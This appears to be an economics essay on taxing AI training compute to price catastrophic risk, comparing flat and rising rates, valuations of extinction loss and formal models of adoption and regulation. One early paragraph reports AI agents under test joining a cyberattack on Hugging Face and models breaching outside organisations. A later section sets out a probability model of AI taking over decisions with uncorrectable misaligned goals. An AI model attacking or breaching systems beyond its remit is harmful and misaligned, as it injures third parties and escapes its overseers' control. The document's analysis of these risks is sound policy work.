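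Catastrophic risk is the reason for taxing training itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, proposes a tax on training runs that grows faster than the run's size. He thinks most of the danger comes from training at too large a scale, which he says has "potentially limitless negative externalities".

In a hackathon entry on slowing down AI, Sammet and Wale proposed a tax that, in its simplest form, is a fixed rate times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the bytes of training data. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so this is close to a tax per FLOP. They set the rate so that the tax would be $1 billion for ChatGPT, about 200 times what they thought a training run cost, and very little for a small model that detects skin cancer.

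They call their tax Pigouvian, and it does address an external harm. But they chose the $1 billion to discourage training and did not estimate the damage, so the tax is closer to a choke price. Mowshowitz doesn't suggest a rate.

No government appears to have enacted a tax on training compute by December 2026. The nearest thing may be in Virginia, where lawmakers approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Federal taxes on data centres were all still proposals in November. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sets out options for local, state and federal governments, but none of the 34 options mentions training runs or training compute in its title. The closest are taxes on data-centre electricity, cloud computing, computer equipment, data and tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes).

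### Why charge for computation?

A good tax base, the quantity on which a government charges a tax, is easy to observe and hard to hide. Computation does well on both counts. Cloud companies bill their customers for it, and Sammet and Wale note that most servers with AI chips already log who ran what. The largest training runs need thousands of these chips in buildings that an inspector can find, and few companies can afford them. A commenter on their proposal guessed that no more than about 20 firms could meaningfully advance AI's general abilities. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, so developers selling there have to track how much computation they use.

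The alternatives have serious problems. There is no agreed scale for how capable a model is, let alone how dangerous. A tax on using models is easier to define, but Mowshowitz argues that it could make things worse. He was responding to a proposal for a small tax on each API call, which is a request that a program sends to a model. Suppose a task takes 20 calls to a small model at 0.1 cents each, for a total of 2 cents, or one call to a powerful model at 5 cents. A tax of 1 cent per call raises the cost to 22 cents with the small model and 6 cents with the powerful one, so users switch to the powerful one and developers have more reason to train it.

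A tax on sales also comes too late for harm that a developer causes before it sells anything. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents under test had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

Two training runs that use the same amount of compute can differ greatly in the danger they create. One might train a weather model, and the other an agent that writes and runs its own code. A developer that uses 10% more compute to train its model to refuse dangerous requests would owe 10% more tax, although its model would probably do less harm.

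### The same ability for less computation

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so any fixed rate per FLOP will tax the same ability less over time. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the government charges $1 per 10^18 FLOP. The developer would owe $100 million. The table shows what a developer would owe for the same ability in later years if the computation needed falls to a third or a sixth each year.

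| Years from now | FLOP needed, falling 3 times a year | Tax | FLOP needed, falling 6 times a year | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $100 million | 10^26 | $100 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $33 million | 1.7 × 10^25 | $17 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $3.7 million | 4.6 × 10^23 | $460,000 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | $410,000 | 1.3 × 10^22 | $13,000 |

A tax that applied only above 10^25 FLOP would stop covering the dangerous run after about 25 months at the slower pace and 15 months at the faster one.

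The government could keep the tax on the dangerous ability at $100 million by raising the rate, but after three years it would have to multiply the rate by 27 at the slower pace, or by 216 at the faster. The tax on a run of 10^24 FLOP would then rise from $1 million to $27 million or $216 million, even if the run trained a narrow model for reading medical scans. The government would also have to guess the pace correctly. If it assumed three times a year and the actual pace was six, the tax on the dangerous ability would fall to $12.5 million after three years, an eighth of what it intended.

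Training compute also leaves out the computation used after training. Many models give better answers if they compute for longer, so a developer can partly make up for a smaller training run by using more computation for each query.

Suppose a developer can train either a model with 10^26 FLOP that uses 10^15 FLOP per answer, or one with a tenth of the training compute that performs equally well by using 10^16 FLOP per answer. Computation costs $1 per 10^18 FLOP before tax. The smaller training run saves $90 million, but each answer costs 0.9 cents more, so the smaller model is cheaper overall if it will give fewer than 10 billion answers. A tax on training of $1 per 10^18 FLOP doubles the saving to $180 million and raises the break-even point to 20 billion answers. Developers who expect between 10 and 20 billion answers will therefore switch to the smaller model and get the same performance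 for a tenth of the tax.

Taxing all computation at the same rate would put the line back at 10 billion. Mowshowitz suggests something like this as a possible addition, and would make any charge on use proportional to computation so that people don't waste effort making fewer, longer requests. But this would also tax every recipe and school essay that people ask a model for, and the government would have to track computation that may happen on a student's own computer.

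### The first model and its imitators

A carbon tax charges everyone the same rate because a thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much damage as one. The commenter who counted the firms thinks AI is different, because the first company to train a model beyond anything that exists may add a great deal of risk, while the next company to train a similar model adds less. On this view, taxing the training of a model well behind the best ones would not improve safety.

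Suppose the first model at a new level does $1 billion of expected harm, and each of four later models of the same size does $50 million. The total is $1.2 billion, so an equal tax on all five runs would have to be $240 million each to cover it. If the first developer expects to gain $500 million from its model, it pays the tax and trains, and society loses $500 million. If each imitator expects to gain $150 million, the tax stops all four, although each would have made society $100 million better off once the first model existed. If the charge were instead $1 billion for the first model and $50 million for each later one, nobody would train at the new level, which is the best result with these numbers.

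How much this matters depends on how the harm comes about. Suppose instead that every run has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster. Five runs then have a 4.9% chance of at least one disaster, and the fifth adds 0.96 percentage points, almost as much as the first. An equal charge would then be nearly right. Later models could even be worse than the first, if their developers are less careful or publish them for anyone to download and misuse. The commenter admitted relying on an intuition about where the risk comes from, and nobody has much evidence on that question.

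The commenter suggested taxing only models with at least 30% as many parameters as the largest so far, in proportion to how far they exceed that threshold. This would exempt small models, but imitators would still pay most of what the leader pays. Suppose the same rule applied to training compute, and the largest run so far used 10^26 FLOP. The threshold would be 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a developer that trained with 10^27 would be taxed on 9.7 × 10^26. That run would raise the threshold to 3 × 10^26, so an imitator that matched it would be taxed on 7 × 10^26 and pay 72% as much. Charging only for compute beyond the previous record would exempt the imitator, but it would also exempt a developer that reached a new level of ability through better methods, without a larger run.

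### Charging large runs at a higher rate

Mowshowitz's rising schedule would spare ordinary users better than a flat rate. For example, the tax could be proportional to the square of the computation and still be $100 million at 10^26 FLOP.

| Size of run in FLOP | Flat rate | Rate that rises with size |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1 million | $10,000 |
| 10^25 | $10 million | $1 million |
| 10^26 | $100 million | $100 million |
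| 10^27 | $1 billion | $10 billion |

Universities and small companies would owe almost nothing, and a developer planning a run ten times larger than today's would face a charge of $10 billion. The leading developer usually has the largest run, so the rising schedule would also usually charge the first mover more, but an imitator with an equally large run would pay the same.

The rising schedule goes out of date faster, though. After three years, the tax on the dangerous ability would fall from $100 million to about $137,000 if the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year, and to about $2,100 if it falls by a factor of six. Sammet and Wale chose a flat rate partly for this reason. In their example, a model with a dangerous number of parameters owes $1 trillion, and then somebody achieves the same ability with half as many. Under a flat rate the fee is still $500 billion, which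 nobody can pay, while under a steep enough schedule it might shrink by a factor of a million. A steep schedule therefore requires the government to know fairly precisely how large a model has to be before it is dangerous, much as a cap on pollution works best near a known threshold.

A rising rate also encourages developers to split up training runs. A developer that divides a run of 10^26 FLOP into ten equal stages, each taxed separately, owes $10 million instead of $100 million. The government can prevent this by calculating the tax on all the computation used to train the model so far, then subtracting the tax already paid. But anyone who builds on a large model then pays the top rate for a small change. A hospital that uses another 10^24 FLOP to train a 10^26 FLOP model on hospital records would owe about $2 million, compared with $10,000 for training a new model with the same amount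 of added computation. A flat rate avoids both problems because the tax depends only on the computation added.

Another commenter thought developers might train several smaller models and combine them. Sammet and Wale doubted it, because they expected a model to need its full size during training to learn complicated things.

### What counts as training, and where it happens

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, thinks no legislature could define taxable compute properly. He asks whether the definition would include a chip that renders video game graphics, or a phone that corrects spelling. In his view, companies will avoid any narrow definition by relabelling what they do, while a broad one will tax everything with a processor. He also expects medical, climate and military users to lobby for exemptions.

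A high threshold handles his simplest examples. A laptop performing 10^13 operations a second would need more than 30,000 years to reach 10^25 operations. The hard cases arise inside the AI companies. A developer may run an old model for months to write practice material for a new one, which could count as using the old model or as training the new one. It may abandon a dozen experiments before the run that succeeds. Chips can also do several operations on short, imprecise numbers in the time that one operation on a longer number takes, so a tax per operation would push developers towards longer numbers for no good reason. The tax authority can write a rule for each case, but every rule creates a new boundary that companies can exploit.

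Developers can also avoid a tax by moving their training runs. Albrecht expects that a tax in the United States alone would send runs to Canada, the Gulf states or anywhere else with cheap electricity and lower taxes, and the National Law Review's *Will Businesses be Taxed for Using AI?* gives a similar warning. This matters less for local harms than for global ones. If a tax on electricity drives a data centre out of Ohio, the data centre stops burdening Ohio's grid, but the risk of a global catastrophe doesn't depend on where the computers are. If a developer spends $30 million to move a run abroad and avoid a $100 million tax, the model is just as dangerous, the treasury collects nothing and the $30 million is wasted.

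A government could instead tax any model that people use within its borders, wherever the developer trained it. Mowshowitz points out that officials can always ask whether anyone has paid the tax on a model that is in use. Such a tax would give a country with many customers a good deal of power over foreign developers, but none over a model that a company or an army abroad keeps for itself.

A government could also tax its own companies on what they do abroad. AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* reports that President Trump threatened in November 2026 to charge US companies "a tremendous tax" if they build data centres in other countries. He gave no details, and his aim was to keep construction at home, but a government could use the same power to stop developers from avoiding a training tax. The article also mentions new US rules to restrict remote access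 to advanced American chips and servers. Such controls make it harder for developers to train large models where the US government can't reach them.

### Should governments tax an input at all?

Albrecht's main objection is that a compute tax falls on something businesses use in production. This would apply even if everyone agreed on a definition of compute and nobody moved to avoid the tax. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government that needs revenue should generally tax what consumers buy, not what businesses use to produce it. Suppose a drug company can test a molecule with $100 of computation or $110 of laboratory work. A 20% tax on computation raises its cost to $120, so the company uses the laboratory. Society spends $10 more than it needed to, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the finished drug would raise money without changing how the company tests it.

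Data centres are also capital, and Albrecht cites a second standard result, that governments should not tax capital. Investors respond to such a tax by building less, and workers with less equipment earn lower wages. These are strong arguments against using the tax to raise revenue. Albrecht adds that US spending on computation is small relative to the economy, so even a high tax rate would not fund something like a basic income. Korinek, who takes the threat to jobs seriously, also thinks the tax would raise little money.

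The rule against taxing inputs does not apply to inputs that harm other people. If the $100 of computation also does $15 of harm to others, its full cost is $115, and the laboratory at $110 is the better choice. Without a tax, the company picks the computation and society loses $5. A $15 tax would lead the company to choose the laboratory instead. Korinek and Lockwood include taxes on harmful externalities among the standard lessons of tax theory, and they state that their analysis leaves out the social harms of AI and existential risk. Their comparison with steel is therefore not an argument against taxing dangerous training runs.

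Albrecht accepts Pigou's principle, but he thinks it may justify a subsidy instead of a tax. When one company trains a model or makes a chip, others can learn from its experience without paying for it. AI is also a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, which leads to inventions in other industries that the original producers never profit from. If each 10^18 FLOP does 10 cents of harm and brings outsiders 30 cents of benefit, the right policy is a 20-cent subsidy. He does not recommend one, because he suspects that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, keeps most of the benefit of what it learns, and he doubts that anyone could design the subsidy well.

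His argument is stronger against a tax on all computation than against a tax on the largest training runs. Suppose all computation brings outsiders 30 cents of benefit per 10^18 FLOP, and only the 10% used in the most dangerous runs does harm, at $2 per 10^18 FLOP. The average harm is 20 cents, so the best single rate is a subsidy of 10 cents on everything, including the dangerous runs. With separate rates, the government would subsidise ordinary computation by 30 cents and tax the dangerous runs at $1.70.

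Some of the benefits also create risks. What rivals learn from the leading developer helps them serve their customers, but it also helps them sooner develop any dangerous abilities the leader already has.

Albrecht distrusts arguments from externalities in general, because people can use them to justify a subsidy by asserting that AI is wonderful or a tax by asserting that it will kill everyone. He is right that neither side has measured much. But as with carbon, having no tax means setting the price at zero, which is right only if the external harms and benefits happen to cancel out.

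## How large would a tax on a training run be if it priced the risk of catastrophe?

A Pigouvian tax on a training run would start from the probability of catastrophe that the run adds, Δp, multiplied by the loss from a catastrophe, L. The government would then subtract whatever part of that expected loss the developer already bears, and any benefit the run brings to outsiders:

tax = Δp × L − developer's own expected loss − external benefit

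Nobody has measured Δp for any training run, and economists' values for L differ by a factor of thousands. The probabilities, losses and benefits in the example below are therefore illustrative. Only the run's size and cost come from an estimate of a real run.

### A worked example

If the catastrophe kills all 8.2 billion people and each life is valued at about $1.2 million, the loss is about $10 quadrillion, or 100 years of world output at $100 trillion a year. The $1.2 million follows Weitzman's very rough rule that a statistical life is worth 100 times a year's consumption. Using the American figure of $10 million for everyone would make the loss, and the tax, about eight times as large.

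The training run for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a convenient example. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and in July 2026 still listed it as the largest known. It also estimates that the run cost $490 million in hardware and electricity, or about $1 per 10^18 FLOP. Both estimates rest on vague public statements by xAI.

| Added probability of extinction | Expected deaths | Tax on the run | Tax per 10^18 FLOP | Tax as a multiple of the run's cost |
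|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 82 | $100 million | $0.20 | 0.2 |
| 1 in a million | 8,200 | $10 billion | $20 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | $1 trillion | $2,000 | 2,000 |

The taxes in the table are Δp × L, without subtracting the developer's own expected loss. Subtracting it would hardly change them. A company worth $1 trillion would lose all of that value in an extinction, but this is only 0.01% of the total loss, so the subtraction would reduce the $10 billion tax in the middle row by $1 million.

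Benefits to outsiders can matter much more. If the run gives them $3 billion in benefits that the developer can't charge for, the tax in the middle row falls to $7 billion, and the tax in the top row becomes a $2.9 billion subsidy.

A training run could also cause disasters short of extinction. At the same value per life, an engineered pandemic that killed 1% of the world's population would cost $100 trillion. If a run added a one-in-10,000 chance of such a pandemic, the tax for that risk alone would be $10 billion. A full calculation would add up the expected damages from every kind of disaster without counting the same deaths twice.

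### When does the tax become a ban?

A tax on a training run works as a ban once it exceeds the choke price, which is what the developer expects to gain from the run. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of $10 quadrillion, a developer that expects to gain $1 billion would cancel the run if it raises the probability of catastrophe by more than one in 10 million. The threshold is one in a million for a developer that expects to gain $10 billion, and one in 100,000 for one that expects to gain $100 billion.

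The largest companies could probably pay a higher tax than the cost of Grok 4 suggests. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a $10 billion tax would equal about three months of that spending. Anthropic might pay that once for a run it expected to earn a lot from, but it could hardly pay it for every experiment. A $1 trillion tax would equal about 25 years of spending at that rate and would stop any run.

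So the tax in the top row of the table is an ordinary business cost, the tax in the middle row stops some developers, and the tax in the bottom row stops all of them. A 100-fold error in either the probability or the loss is enough to move a run from one row to the next.

### What the loss is worth to people alive today

The simplest way to estimate the loss is to apply the value that governments already put on lives. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the $10 million per life that US agencies use. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to a person, more than a year of American output per person ($85,000). For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the disease had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

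Ten million dollars is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. If the disaster comes ten years from now, that ratio falls to about 120, because the average person will have fewer years left to lose and the loss is discounted. Jones doesn't apply the ratio to the whole world, but doing so gives a loss of $12 quadrillion, close to the $10 quadrillion in the worked example.

Jones uses these numbers to work out how much to spend on making AI safer, assuming companies will build it anyway. In his main case, AI brings a 1% risk of extinction within ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with risks between 0 and 2% and a wide range of other assumptions.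 The best share averaged 8.1%, but in a third of the simulations it was zero.

A best budget of zero doesn't imply a tax of zero. Jones gets zero when the risk is very small or when spending does little to reduce it. In the second case a training run may still do great expected harm, and refraining from it may be the only way to avoid that harm. His budget depends on how well safety research works, while the tax depends on how much risk the run adds. (He ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research, but doesn't propose a rate.)

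### Why risk aversion changes some answers and not others

Economists have also asked how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for the faster growth AI might bring. Some of the benefits of that growth would go to people other than the developer, and the government would have to subtract those benefits from the expected harm when setting the tax.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% for every year people use it, and that each year of use brings a 1% risk of extinction. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

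v < g/δ

where g is the 10% growth, δ is the 1% risk, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American, Jones puts a year of life at $250,000 and a year's consumption at $40,000, so v is about 6. Since g/δ is 10, people should use AI until they are rich enough for v to reach 10.

How soon that happens depends on η, relative risk aversion. At η = 1, v rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At η = 2, v reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher, after 4.5 years and a 4% chance of extinction. At η = 3, the chance is 2%. But if each year of use brings a 2% risk, g/δ is only 5, and people shouldn't use the AI at all, whatever η is. Jones chose the 1% and 2% annual risks only as illustrations. With his other numbers unchanged, people shouldn't use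 the AI at all if the risk is above about 1.7% a year.

When η is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, however much people consume. (The dismal theorem's problem was that well-being had no lower limit, which Jones avoids by giving death a finite value.) At η = 2, Jones puts the well-being of an average American at 6 units and the limit at 7, so infinite consumption would be worth at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction. If ordinary growth were going to double consumption anyway, that maximum would fall to one in 14. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* likewise finds that allowing for growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risks.

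Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much more cautious conclusions. They compare a world without an AI takeover, where the economy grows at 1.75% a year, with one where AI runs the economy. If the AI's goals match human interests, growth rises to 30% a year forever. If they don't, everyone dies at once. With a discount rate of 3%, people should accept an extinction risk of 45% at η = 1, 0.28% at η = 1.5 and about 0.001% at η = 2. Growiec and Prettner emphasise the 0.28% figure because they consider an η of 1.5 realistic.

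At η = 2, Jones would accept a risk thousands of times higher, even though he assumes slower growth from AI. The main reason is that a year of life is worth far more in Growiec and Prettner's model. They set well-being to zero at a subsistence level of consumption. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, so for somebody who lives on $40,000 a year, subsistence would be less than a dollar a year. At η = 2, that person would value a year of life at nearly $1.9 billion, compared with $250,000 in Jones's model.

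The table below uses their growth rates and discount rate, but its last three rows use Jones's value for a year of life instead of theirs. It also shows the tax on a run that adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, assuming the world consumes $100 trillion a year and would otherwise have the 30% growth.

| η | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Risk people should accept | Tax for a one-in-a-million risk |
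|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 (Growiec and Prettner) | 45% | $69 billion |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | $1.4 trillion |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | $160 trillion |
| 1 | 6 (Jones) | 59% | $53 billion |
| 1.5 | 6 | 16% | $26 billion |
| 2 | 6 | 8% | $23 billion |

The $160 trillion figure is hard to take seriously, because it exceeds what the world produces in a year and the risk is only one in a million. With Jones's value, the tax varies only between $23 billion and $53 billion, and a higher η slightly lowers it, because the growth people would miss is worth less to them. Risk aversion still greatly affects how much danger is worth accepting for growth, but the 0.28% limit depends at least as much on an implausible subsistence level.

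A low η can also produce infinite values. At η = 0.7, with the same growth and discount rates, Growiec and Prettner find that endless 30% growth is infinitely valuable, so people should accept any risk short of certain extinction. If a government priced in even a small chance that a training run would bring about that future, it would owe the developer an infinite subsidy, which is no more useful as a price than an infinite tax.

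Growiec and Prettner's results at η = 1 look sounder, since the value of life they imply is less than twice Jones's. At that setting, people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The economy would still grow 30% a year, so within eight years they would be consuming more than before the sacrifice.

The tax should also rise as people get richer. If consumption doubles, Jones's formula makes a year of life worth 2.2 times as many dollars at η = 1, 4.3 times as many at η = 2 and 8.5 times as many at η = 3. The $10 billion tax would grow to $22 billion, $43 billion or $85 billion for the same added risk. For the same reason, Jones expects poorer people to be more willing to gamble on AI than richer people. At η = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a v of 2.5 and would tolerate a risk of up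 to 4% for each year of 10% growth. People in some countries would therefore find a single worldwide tax too high and people in others would find it too low, even if they all agreed about the danger.

### Later generations and longer lives

All the taxes so far leave out the value of people who are not yet born. Jones tries a modest correction, assuming that future people are as numerous as those alive today and that each loses twice as much, a whole life instead of half of one. This triples the loss, so a $10 billion tax becomes $30 billion. The best budget for safety research rises less, from 15.8% to 29.5% of output, because each further dollar of research removes less risk.

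Nothing obvious limits the correction to a factor of three. If the loss is 100 times $10 quadrillion, a one-in-a-million risk costs $1 trillion, and a tax that high would effectively ban the training run. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, think democratic governments can't base policy on the value of the far future, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. A government that took their advice would set the tax using a loss of about $10 quadrillion.

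Caring more about the future can also strengthen the case for AI, since later generations would share in the growth. In Growiec and Prettner's model with η = 1, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1% raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 45% to 69%. With η = 1.5, the same change lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.22%, because well-being is already near its limit and further growth adds little.

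Medical progress is the clearest reason for a lower tax. Jones points out that longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so their value doesn't fade as people get richer. In the worked example, the run taxed at $10 billion causes 8,200 expected deaths. If the same run led to medical advances that saved 8,200 lives, and the developer earned nothing from them, the two would cancel and the right tax would be zero, whatever value the government put on a life. In practice they wouldn't cancel exactly, because medicine mostly saves older people, who have fewer years left, and a developer that sells the treatment has already been paid for part of the benefit.

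The effect could be very large for AI as a whole. Jones discounts future well-being using a discount rate and a death rate. Suppose those rates are 2% and 1% a year, and that only people alive today count. If AI halved the death rate and did nothing else, the gain would justify a one-in-six risk of extinction, even at η = 2. That assumes the longer lives depend on the risky AI. If ordinary research or safer, specialised AI systems could find the same treatments a few years later, the risky AI should be credited only with providing them sooner.

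### The risk that one run adds

Expert estimates of the total risk differ far more than the values of a life do. Growiec and Prettner list published estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, put it below 0.01%, a group of experienced forecasters at 0.38%, Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, at 50%, and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording.

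Even if the experts agreed, a regulator couldn't take the tax on a single run directly from their answers, because the experts estimate the danger from all AI development over decades. One way to estimate a single run's share is to divide the total risk by the total computation. Suppose the total risk is 10% and the world uses 10^30 FLOP for training while that risk lasts. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is 1/2,000 of the total, so its share of the risk is one in 20,000 and its tax is $500 billion. But nobody knows whether the total will be closer to 10^30 FLOP or 10^33 FLOP, which would reduce the share to one in 20 million and the tax to $500 million.

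The division also gives the average risk per unit of computation, while a Pigouvian tax should price the marginal risk. Suppose 100 equal runs together create a 10% risk. If every run adds the same risk, each adds 0.1 percentage points. If the risk rises with the square of the number of runs, the first run adds 0.001 points and the hundredth adds about 0.2. If the risk rises with the square root, the first run adds a full point and the hundredth adds about 0.05. All three patterns fit the same expert estimate of 10%, but the tax on the first run would be a thousand times as high under the square-root pattern as under the squared one.

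In one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, the yearly chance of extinction rises with consumption towards a fixed maximum. With their numbers, today's consumption already puts it at about 90% of that maximum, and doubling consumption would raise it by only about a tenth. Further growth therefore adds little to the danger, even if the total danger is great. In another scenario, the yearly chance never levels off, and every tenfold rise in consumption adds the same amount. Growiec and Prettner chose both formulas for illustration, and there is no evidence yet to show which is closer to the truth.

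A run can even reduce the total risk. Growiec and Prettner break the danger down into four steps: AI becomes able to do all human work (p1), it takes over the important decisions (p2), its goals conflict with human interests (p3), or its goals start out well but go wrong later and nobody can correct them (p4). The probability of disaster is

p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

If all four probabilities are 50%, the total is 19%. A run that raises p1 by 0.1 percentage points adds about 0.04 points to the total. But if researchers also use the trained model to learn how to give AI systems better goals, and that lowers p3 by more than 0.3 points, the total falls and the right tax is negative.

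The government should base the tax on how the danger changes when the total amount of training changes. Taxing one company may barely reduce the danger, because a competitor would train a similar model a few months later, but a tax on every developer also discourages the competitor. If the tax were based on each run separately, every developer could argue that its own run adds almost nothing, and none of them would pay for the risk they create together.

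With no good estimate of the marginal risk, a regulator could average several guesses with equal weight, as with any other uncertain damage. The three probabilities in the worked example average about one in 30,000, which gives a tax of $337 billion and would amount to a ban. The highest guess accounts for 99% of that tax. If the regulator instead gives the highest guess a weight of only 1% and puts the rest on one in 100 million, the tax is still about $10 billion, a hundred times what it would be if the regulator ignored the highest guess.

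## Would a compute tax lead developers to the right decisions, or would limits or liability do better?

A tax on training only helps if developers respond to it in the right way. Economists have built several formal models of how they might respond. The models lead to different conclusions, mostly because their assumptions differ about what developers believe, what they can afford to pay and how people learn about the danger. None of the models includes a flat charge per FLOP, but each has implications for one.

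### Waiting to see whether a disaster is coming

Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy in which each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries that have switched will be unable to switch back and will keep doing harm. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

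An industry should switch once this year's gain exceeds the expected cost of getting stuck. Let N be what the industry produces with the new technology and O what it produces with the old one. In the simplest version of the model, it should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

Here μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly chance that it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the industry is then stuck with the new technology. The harm is δ times what the industry produces with the new technology, ρ is the discount rate, and the two g's are the growth rates of the technologies.

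In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the two technologies start out equally good. The old one improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, and the discount rate is 4%. There is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the industries using the new technology would be stuck with it. The harm ranges evenly across industries from one to five times their output.

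After 30 years without a disaster, μ has fallen from 20% to 5.3%. The old technology produces 0.835 for every 1 the new one produces, so switching gains 0.165 a year. For an industry whose harm would be twice its output, getting stuck would cost 113 in present value. The chance of getting stuck that year is about 0.13%, so the expected cost is 0.15 and the industry should switch. If the harm would be three times its output, the expected cost is 0.24 and it should wait. The adoption threshold, the level of harm below which industries should switch, is about 2.2 times output.

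| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Threshold if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Industries that should have switched | Threshold at 3.8% a year | Industries that should have switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.3 | none | 0.9 | none |
| 20 | 8% | 1.1 | 3% | 1.2 | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 2.2 | 29% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 4.1 | 78% | 2.2 | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | above 5 | all | above 5 | all |

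The technology that grows faster should spread more slowly for most of this period, even though the government in the model is risk-neutral. This is because the harm grows with the technology's power. At 3.8% growth, the harm grows almost as fast as discounting shrinks it, so getting stuck with the technology does far more damage in present value. This result depends on the harm being larger than the industry's output. Acemoglu and Lensman find that when the harm is smaller, faster growth raises the best rate of adoption.

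Companies switch to a new technology too early if they bear only part of the harm. A tax on using it can correct this if each industry pays for the expected harm it imposes on others. Suppose that, in year 30, an industry would do harm worth three times its output but bear only a third of it. The right tax is about 19% of the industry's output, and it leads the industry to delay switching.

A single tax rate for all industries usually can't do this. Suppose a social media industry would do harm worth four times its output and bear a quarter of that harm, while a machine-tool industry would do harm worth twice its output and bear three quarters. In year 30, with 2.6% growth, the machine-tool makers should switch and the social media companies should wait. A tax would have to be at least 11% of output to make the social media companies wait, but anything above about 6% would also stop the machine-tool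 makers from switching. A uniform tax can delay every industry without changing which goes first. It gives the best result only if the industries that do the most harm to society also bear the most themselves.

A flat charge per FLOP has the same defect, since both industries would pay the same amount for the same computation. The charge would also have to change over time. With 2.6% growth, the right tax in the model falls by about 1.4% a year at first, as people become more confident that no disaster is coming. If a disaster would take 50 years to appear on average, people would learn too slowly and the tax would rise instead.

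Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox" for cases where a uniform tax fails. Industries with low potential harm may use the technology freely, while the government bars the others until a set date. This can improve the order in which industries adopt the technology, and combining it with a tax works better than either alone. The government still has to know roughly which uses are dangerous.

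The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology. If problems show up only in use, society learns nothing about them by keeping every industry waiting.

### Developers who are more optimistic than the regulator

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, people learn about an AI system by using it. A developer can release the system to everyone at once or test it on a limited number of users, and a year later it can expand the release or withdraw the system. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator about the harm to outsiders, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic the developer is.

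Suppose the system is worth $100 a year to each of a million users, and the developer can charge them that much. The regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that it does $1,000 of harm to outsiders per user and an 80% chance that it does none. The expected harm is $200 per user, so releasing it to everyone immediately would be a mistake. But a test on a share x of the users would reveal whether the system is harmful with probability √x. Each test user costs society a net $100 on average, while knowing the truth would be worth $80 million next year. The best test has 160,000 users and a 40% chance of revealing the truth.

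Now suppose the developer thinks the chance of harm is only 5% and would suffer none of it. The table compares four policies over the two years, using the regulator's probabilities.

| Policy | Users in the first year | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 1,000,000 | −$200 million |
| Tax on the harm that actually occurs | 1,000,000 | −$20 million |
| Tax in advance on the harm the regulator expects | 226,000 | $15.4 million |
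| Limit of 160,000 users, then approval or withdrawal | 160,000 | $16 million |

A tax on actual harm fails in the first year because the developer expects to pay only $50 per user and so releases the system to everyone. The advance tax makes the developer pay $200 per user whatever it believes. But the developer is nearly sure that a test would bring good news, so it is willing to lose money on a larger test than society should want. The regulator could correct for this if it knew the developer's beliefs. It can't just ask, because developers would pay less if they claimed to be pessimistic.

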